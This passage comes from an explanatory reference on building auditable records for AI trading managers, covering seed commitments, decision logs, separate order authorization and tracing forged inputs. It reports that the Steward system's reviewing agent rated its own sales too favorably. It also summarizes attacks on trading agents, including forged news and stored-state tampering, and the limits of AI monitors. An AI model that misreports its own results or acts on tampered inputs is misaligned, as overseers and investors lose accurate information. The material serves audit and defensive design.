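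A seed commitment makes this harder. Before the manager runs, the fund chooses the random seed and gives an outsider its hash. After the decision, the fund reveals the seed, and the reviewer checks that it matches the hash, then uses it to repeat the run. The seed has to be long, or the outsider could find it by hashing every possible seed.

In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the vendor sends a hash of its seed and the model's word scores along with each answer, before it learns that the auditor wants a proof. The vendor therefore can't invent a different seed afterward, but it can still try several before it answers. Song's system has a similar gap, because a vendor can keep changing its own contribution to the randomness until it likes the result.

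If the fund alone picks the seed, it could also test many seeds in private before committing to one, at least when it can guess what information the manager will see. An outsider can prevent this by contributing a second random number after the fund has lodged its hash. The software then combines the two numbers with the decision's serial number to get a seed that the fund can't choose and the outsider can't predict.

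An employee might still get a different answer from the same seed by changing a comma in the prompt or waiting a minute for new prices. So the fund would also have to lodge a hash of the prompt and fix the times at which the manager decides. If the fund numbers every run and the log skips from 17 to 19, the reviewer can ask what happened to run 18. Rounding differences also leave a little room for different answers, but the deterministic computing methods described earlier can remove most of it.

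### An unaltered record can still be false

A hash cannot show whether a log entry was true when it was written. Giving an outsider the hash of Khatchadourian's logs would have proved that nobody had changed them, but the temperature they listed for the Claude models would still have been wrong. Kelsey warned in an email, quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written."

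Neither a receipt nor a proof shows that information from an outside source is true. If the news service had received a forged story about the supplier, its signed receipt would still correctly show that it had delivered the story. Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' results from what a proof covers.

If a fund lodges a hash of the manager's rationale before the order goes out, nobody can substitute a better reason undetected after seeing the price. An employee could still enter a false reason, but only before knowing how the trade turned out.

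## What would an auditable record of an AI capital manager contain?

An auditable record would trace each decision from the news the AI manager read to the shares the custodian delivered, and would show who vouches for each entry. Most of the record is text, which costs little to store. Old copies of the model take up far more space, but reviewers' time is probably the largest cost.

### The record of one sale

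Suppose the public fund in the invented sale runs the model itself and the manager decides before the market opens. A complete decision record might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the sale | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Supplier headline, published at 8:21:04 and received at 8:21:09; prices and holdings at 8:30 | The fund's logging software; the news service can confirm the headline |
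| Memory read | The note "main supplier in trouble, reduce on strength", written two weeks earlier | The fund's log of changes to the notes |
| Model version | Hashes of the weights, prompt, tools and settings | The software that started the manager |
| Sampling | The temperature, and a seed whose hash the fund lodged before the run | The fund's software and the outsider holding the hash |
| Tool calls | Two news searches and a holdings lookup, with full requests and replies | The fund's log; the news service's receipts or bills |
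| Full output | Everything the manager wrote, including its first proposal, to sell 3,000,000 shares | The fund's log |
| Rationale | "The holding is 6 percent of the portfolio, against a target of 5 percent" | Only the manager |
| Mandate check | Passed under version 12 of the fund's rules, which cap a single sale at 2,500,000 shares | A separate rule-based program, which a reviewer can rerun |
| Human approval | A named employee cut the sale to 2,000,000 shares and approved it at 9:05 | The employee's signature, with a copy of the screen |
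| Orders and confirmations | The parent order, 400 child orders, executions and delivery of the shares | The broker, the exchange and the custodian |

The record needs both the time the headline was published and the time it reached the fund, because a story published at 8:21 can't have influenced the decision if it arrived after the sale. The fund should also keep the exact text that its software passed to the manager, not just a web link, since the news service may later correct or delete the article.

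Ren and colleagues work through a similar record for a fictional purchase of Nvidia shares, in which only the rationale depends on the agent's own account. The rest comes from records the agent can't change. But a public auditor also has to check the fund, and the fund's own software wrote most of the record. In the invented sale, only the last row comes entirely from outside the fund.

### What researchers record, and what they leave out

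Ren and colleagues looked for ten kinds of evidence, which they call signals, in studies of AI trading agents. From most to least often recorded, they are:

1. the agent's reasoning and stated confidence
2. inputs, with the times they were available
3. the model version and configuration
4. messages between agents
5. repeated evaluation as outcomes arrive
6. changes to memory and other stored state
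7. a link from each order to the intention or authorization behind it
8. human approvals, overrides and referrals
9. records from brokers, exchanges and other outsiders
10. reruns on identical inputs

Of the items on the list, studies most often record the one that can't be confirmed independently of the agent. They seldom record the evidence an auditor would need to connect a decision to an order and to the person who allowed it.

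Ren and colleagues require five of these signals to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the model version and configuration, the link from order to intention, and human intervention. No study they reviewed recorded more than three. For example, Nof1's Alpha Arena kept inputs, reasoning and links to orders, but didn't meet the survey's standard for recording versions or human intervention.

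One person coded the studies, often from summaries, so the counts are provisional. They are also weak evidence of what records trading firms keep privately, since a firm with a compliance department has more reason to log approvals than a researcher testing a trading idea.

### Five months of records from Steward

Steward, a system outside the survey, comes closer to keeping a full record. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a team of nine AI agents that traded US stocks from April 8 to September 10, 2026, with nobody intervening in its trading decisions. It used a paper account, in which the broker simulates trades at live prices without real money.

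Steward logged 1,632 calls to its models over 102 trading days, an average of 16 a day. For each call, it stored the full response, the model used, the amount of text and the cost. It kept the complete input for 95 percent of the calls. Feng and colleagues began saving full inputs only on April 12, which probably explains much of the gap. Steward seems to meet four parts of the five-part test. The fifth part covers records of human intervention, and no one intervened in its trades.

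The complete inputs matter because the agents received less than the whole news feed. Steward's software passed at most 50 news items to the news-reading agent and cut each summary to 300 characters. An investigator who had only the original articles would have overestimated how much information that agent had.

Because the inputs were saved, Feng and colleagues could use a computer to check more of the agents' figures than a person could check by hand. They extracted 254,094 numbers from 750 pieces of recorded reasoning and looked for each one in what the agent had received or written. They found 96.1 percent directly and 99.9 percent after allowing for calculations such as ratios. Only three numbers looked invented. When they compared the reasoning with another day's inputs, about 22 percent of the numbers matched, so the original matches weren't just coincidences. The test doesn't show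 which numbers influenced a trade.

The records also showed that Steward's assessment of its own trades was too favorable. The agent that reviewed them rated 134 of 163 sales correct, but the shares that agents had chosen to sell gained another $19,900 after Steward sold them for a profit of $800.

Steward's design made some decisions easier to reconstruct. An agent chose what percentage of the portfolio to hold in a stock, and ordinary code calculated how many shares to trade. A reviewer can recalculate the number of shares exactly, even though the agent might choose a different percentage on another run.

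### A separate program that authorizes each order

An AI manager that can send any order it likes leaves the fund with no record of who allowed the order, because nobody had to. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, propose letting the agent ask for a trade but not make one. For the invented sale, their system would work like this:

1. The manager fills in a structured request, with the stock, the number of shares, the broker and a time limit.
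2. A rule-based program checks the manager's identity, its mandate, the current rules and any human approval.
3. If everything passes, the program issues a signed permission that contains a hash of that exact request. If not, it refuses and records a reason code.
4. The gateway to the broker accepts the order only if the permission is genuine, matches the order, hasn't expired and hasn't been used before.

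If someone changed 2,000,000 shares to 2,500,000 after the approval, the hash would no longer match and the gateway would refuse the order. Auditors can also rely on the reason code to explain at least the authorization, because the program follows fixed rules and rerunning the check on the saved inputs must give the same answer.

Gong and colleagues tested three designs on 48 prepared cases, including 36 attacks and eight valid requests.

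| Design | Attacks accepted | Valid requests accepted | Evidence fields recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent places orders directly | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 13 |
| Checks alongside the agent, before the order | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 13 |
| Separate authorization | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 13 of 13 |

The middle design caught excessive amounts and missing approvals, but not a recipient changed after the check or a permission used twice. The test used no live AI model, and the researchers chose both the attacks and the defenses, so the perfect score mostly shows that the mechanism works as designed. It doesn't predict how many attacks a working fund would stop.

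Mao and colleagues found something similar when developing trading strategies. In 14 of 30 runs, they replaced a strategy after its approval but before the system saved it as final. An identity check caught all 14 replacements, and without it all 14 went through.

A permission shows only that the fund's rules allowed a sale, not that the rules were sensible or why the manager wanted to sell. The design also fails if the manager can reach the broker some other way, so the fund has to close every other route and an auditor has to look for any it missed.

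### Keeping track of a manager that changes every day

A fund can identify each version of its AI manager with a manifest, a short file that lists every component and its hash. The components would include the weights, prompt, tool descriptions, settings, safety filters and the software that runs the model. Each decision record can point to the manifest in force at the time.

The fund also needs a rule that any change, even a one-comma edit to the prompt, requires a new manifest, which spares it from deciding which changes are material. When the manager starts, a small program should hash everything the manager loads, compare the results with the approved manifest and stop the startup if anything differs. At Knight Capital, such a check would have found the old code on the eighth server. A fund that rents its model can't hash the weights, so its manifest would have to give the vendor's version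 number instead.

Steward shows how to keep an auditable record of prompt changes. Each quarter, one of its agents could propose additions to six other agents' prompts. Ordinary code checked every proposal, recorded why it accepted or rejected it, and saved the accepted edits together so the operators could undo them in one step. No proposal could change the risk rules or the prompts of the two agents that enforced discipline.

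Logging a change doesn't show what effect it had. Feng and colleagues tested two proposed prompt additions by replaying old inputs with and without each one. The first had no measurable effect on the portfolio agent's choices. The second told the reviewing agent to recommend action on opportunities it had repeatedly missed, and the agent followed the prescribed form in 5 of 20 replays, compared with none of 20 under the old prompt. The tests cost about $17 and $16. Live results couldn't have isolated the effect of the second addition, because the operators had changed other prompts and the list of stocks at around the same time.

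Keeping old weights takes more space. A model with a trillion parameters occupies 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the fund retrained it every night and kept every copy, the copies from 250 trading days would take up 500 terabytes, or about 17 hard drives of 30 terabytes each before backups. A large fund could manage that, but storing only the changes takes much less space.

- If the fund used ten sets of weights in a year and otherwise changed only prompts and tools, it would need 20 terabytes for the weights and very little for the rest.
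- If it retrained nightly with a method called low-rank adaptation, the original weights would stay fixed and only a small add-on would change. For a block of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, the add-on might consist of two strips of 10,000 by 16. That is 320,000 numbers instead of 100 million, or 0.32 percent. At the same ratio throughout the model, each add-on would take 6.4 gigabytes. One full copy and 250 add-ons would fit in 3.6 terabytes.
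- If nightly retraining changed all the weights slightly, the fund could store the compressed differences from the night before. The saving would depend on how much the weights moved.

The last method is risky because the fund would have to apply 199 sets of changes in order to rebuild version 200, and one damaged file would corrupt every later version. Saving a full copy every 50 versions would limit the damage. The manifest's hash would show whether a rebuilt version matched the original.

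The record should also cover the manager's memory, because two managers with identical weights can trade differently if their notes differ. The fund should log every note the manager writes, edits or deletes, and save a full copy each night, so that it can rebuild the notes as they stood at any minute. At five notes a day and 100 words a note, a year's notes come to less than a megabyte, so the fund has no good reason to discard any.

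### Following a bad input forward

If the fund learns that the supplier headline was forged, and that an earlier forgery led to the note from two weeks earlier, it has to find every decision that either forgery affected, including profitable trades.

1. The reviewer finds every decision whose inputs included a forged story. There are three.
2. The reviewer finds every note the manager wrote during those decisions, and then every later decision that read one of them. This adds 20 decisions, including the sale if it wasn't already on the list.
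3. Some of those 20 decisions produced notes of their own, which influenced eight more.
4. The reviewer repeats the search until it finds nothing new, and ends with 31 decisions.

This works only if the fund recorded which notes the agent read for each decision. Ren and colleagues call for links of this kind, each marked by whether software observed the connection, the agent declared it or someone inferred it. A declared link deserves less trust because it depends on the agent's account of what it used.

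The reviewer could rerun all 31 decisions with and without the forged material to find out which ones depended on it. Running each decision 20 times each way would take 1,240 runs, or about 41 hours if they run in sequence at two minutes each.

The trace can also miss decisions. If the fund retrains the model on its own past notes, the forgery may have affected the weights, making every later version suspect. The fund would also need to record what went into each training run.

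Ren and colleagues describe TradeTrap, an experiment in which tampering with a trading agent's stored state led to a 61 percent loss while the agent's risk controls failed. But in another study of attacks on trading agents, the median loss from a successful attack was zero, so a fund that investigated only its losses would miss many compromised decisions. Ren and colleagues found no study that had tested whether a reviewer could identify every decision affected by a known fault.

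### Why blame is hard to assign among several agents

Many AI trading systems consist of several agents. A news agent might read the news, a portfolio agent propose a sale and a risk agent check the risk. If the news agent misreads a story, the portfolio agent acts on it and the risk agent lets the sale through, any of the three could reasonably get the blame.

Researchers disagree, even in principle, about which agent caused a failure. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed, which would point to the news agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to a checker that should have caught the mistake and didn't, which would point to the risk agent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such failures inherently allow several perspectives.

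*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test, Who&When, which is built from the failure logs of 127 systems. An automated method has to identify from a log which agent was responsible and at which step the decisive mistake occurred.

| Study | Records available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When logs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
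| Deng and colleagues | Who&When logs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | Outputs, inputs and system setup | 66% | 30% |

Deng and colleagues' method first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. In one failed task, an agent retrieved a correct table of films, but another agent overlooked an entry, and the final answer was wrong. The map made it possible to trace the error to the second agent. Better models probably explain part of the improvement too, since one of Zhang and colleagues' original methods found 37.5 percent of the steps when Deng and colleagues ran it on a newer model.

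Chen and colleagues compare fuller and thinner records of the same failures, so their results are more useful for deciding what to log. They also estimate that at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases can't be reliably settled from outputs alone. A fund with a team of agents should therefore log everything each agent received, even when another agent's output already contains most of it.

Higher scores on newer tests call for caution. Deng and colleagues found the right step in 80.3 percent of the text cases they took from Who&When Pro, a successor in which researchers plant the errors. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that a simple program could spot 95 to 100 percent of the planted errors in two of the test's systems by reading each step's reasoning without comparing it with anything else. The program was therefore recognizing traces of the planting, which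 real mistakes in a fund's logs wouldn't have.

None of these tests involved trading. For now, an auditor could use such a method to decide where to look first, but shouldn't rely on it to determine who was at fault.

### Cost, delay, secrecy and size

Keeping these records needn't cost much. Steward's model calls cost at least $455 in total, or about $4.40 a trading day, and storing a few thousand pages of text costs far less. CAT became expensive because it collects trillions of market events, while a single AI manager might produce a few thousand records a day. Approvals and reviews would cost more, since people have to do them.

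Delay matters mainly for fast trading. *SoK* (2026), a review of security for AI agents that buy and pay for things, warns that safeguards such as multiple signatures may be too slow for high-frequency operations. But Steward's morning session took about ten minutes, so a rule check lasting a fraction of a second would hardly affect it. Waiting for a person could be costly when prices are falling. Gong and colleagues would block any order the system can't verify, and would have the fund agree in advance on a manual procedure with its own approvals and records.

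The fund can keep its strategy private by depositing only hashes of its records with an outside party and letting the auditor inspect the originals on the fund's premises. The software should add a long random string to each record before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could guess a short entry, such as an order to sell, and check the guess against the hash.

The volume of text is a harder problem. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls tracing long agent runs by hand prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. Reviewers can leave much of the work to ordinary software, as Feng and colleagues did with a quarter of a million numbers, and a good index helps them find what they still need to review themselves.

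Ren and colleagues also propose an AI audit assistant with read-only access to the records. It would run on a different family of models from the trading agent, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots. It would have to cite a record for each finding, and a person would check those records before signing off. Nobody has tested the full design. In one simulation they describe, a simpler trained detector outperformed AI monitors, which relied partly on names that revealed each agent's role and did noticeably worse when researchers removed the names.

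### A tiered scheme

A fund shouldn't need 300 reruns and a committee to sell a few hundred shares. The scheme below is this reference's own synthesis. No regulator has adopted it, and its thresholds are illustrative.

| Tier | Which decisions | What the fund does |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Every trade, rejected proposal and decision to hold | Keeps the full decision record, runs the mandate check on any order and lodges a hash within a minute |
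| Significant | Trades above 0.5 percent of the fund, and the first trade after a change to the weights or tools | Also requires a named person's approval, and reruns the decision 20 times within a day |
| Disputed | Any trade behind an unexplained loss, complaint or official request, plus the year's five largest | Also preserves all related records, including the vendor's, and reruns the decision 300 times with the main suspect input and 300 times without it |

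The fund keeps the full record even for routine decisions because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. It can decide later how much testing to do, but it can't later log an input it never saved. It should also add up related orders when it assigns tiers, or a manager could avoid the significant tier by selling 400,000 shares on each of five days.

If the manager makes 1,000 decisions a year, of which 100 are significant and ten disputed, the scheme would require 2,000 reruns for the significant ones and 6,000 for the disputed ones. Feng and colleagues' replays cost between 29 and 49 cents a model call. At ten calls per rerun, the year's testing would cost roughly $23,000 to $39,000. That seems reasonable for a fund that sells 2,000,000 shares at a time, though a small fund might test fewer decisions.

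### What a public auditor would sample and test

The auditor should first reconcile the fund's records with the broker's trades and the model vendor's bills. Software can then check all 1,000 decision records for missing fields and broken hashes. If every order has to pass through the authorization program, the auditor can also rerun all the mandate checks, and any result that differs from the recorded one would need an explanation.

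Other tests take longer, so the auditor would run them on a sample. If ten of the 1,000 records had a serious fault, a random sample of about 260 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one faulty record. A sample of 60 would have only a 46 percent chance. The auditor could examine all the disputed decisions and choose the rest at random, making sure to include some decisions to hold.

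For each sampled decision, the auditor would:

- rebuild the version that made it from storage, check its hashes and start it;
- restore the manager's notes to that minute and confirm that they match the text in the logged input;
- compare the approved request with the order the broker received;
- look at the screen the approver saw, and ask what the approver checked;
- rerun the decision with the saved tool replies, and ask about any result that differs.

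The auditor should also test whether the fund can trace a fault. Ren and colleagues found that no study had measured this ability. Working on a separate copy of the manager, the auditor could plant ten false news stories, let the copy run for a simulated month and then tell the fund's staff about one of them. Suppose 50 decisions had that story or a note based on it among their inputs, and the staff listed 48 decisions, 40 of them correctly. They would have found 80 percent of the affected decisions and wrongly flagged eight others. The auditor could repeat the test each year, after the manager had changed, to see whether the staff were improving.
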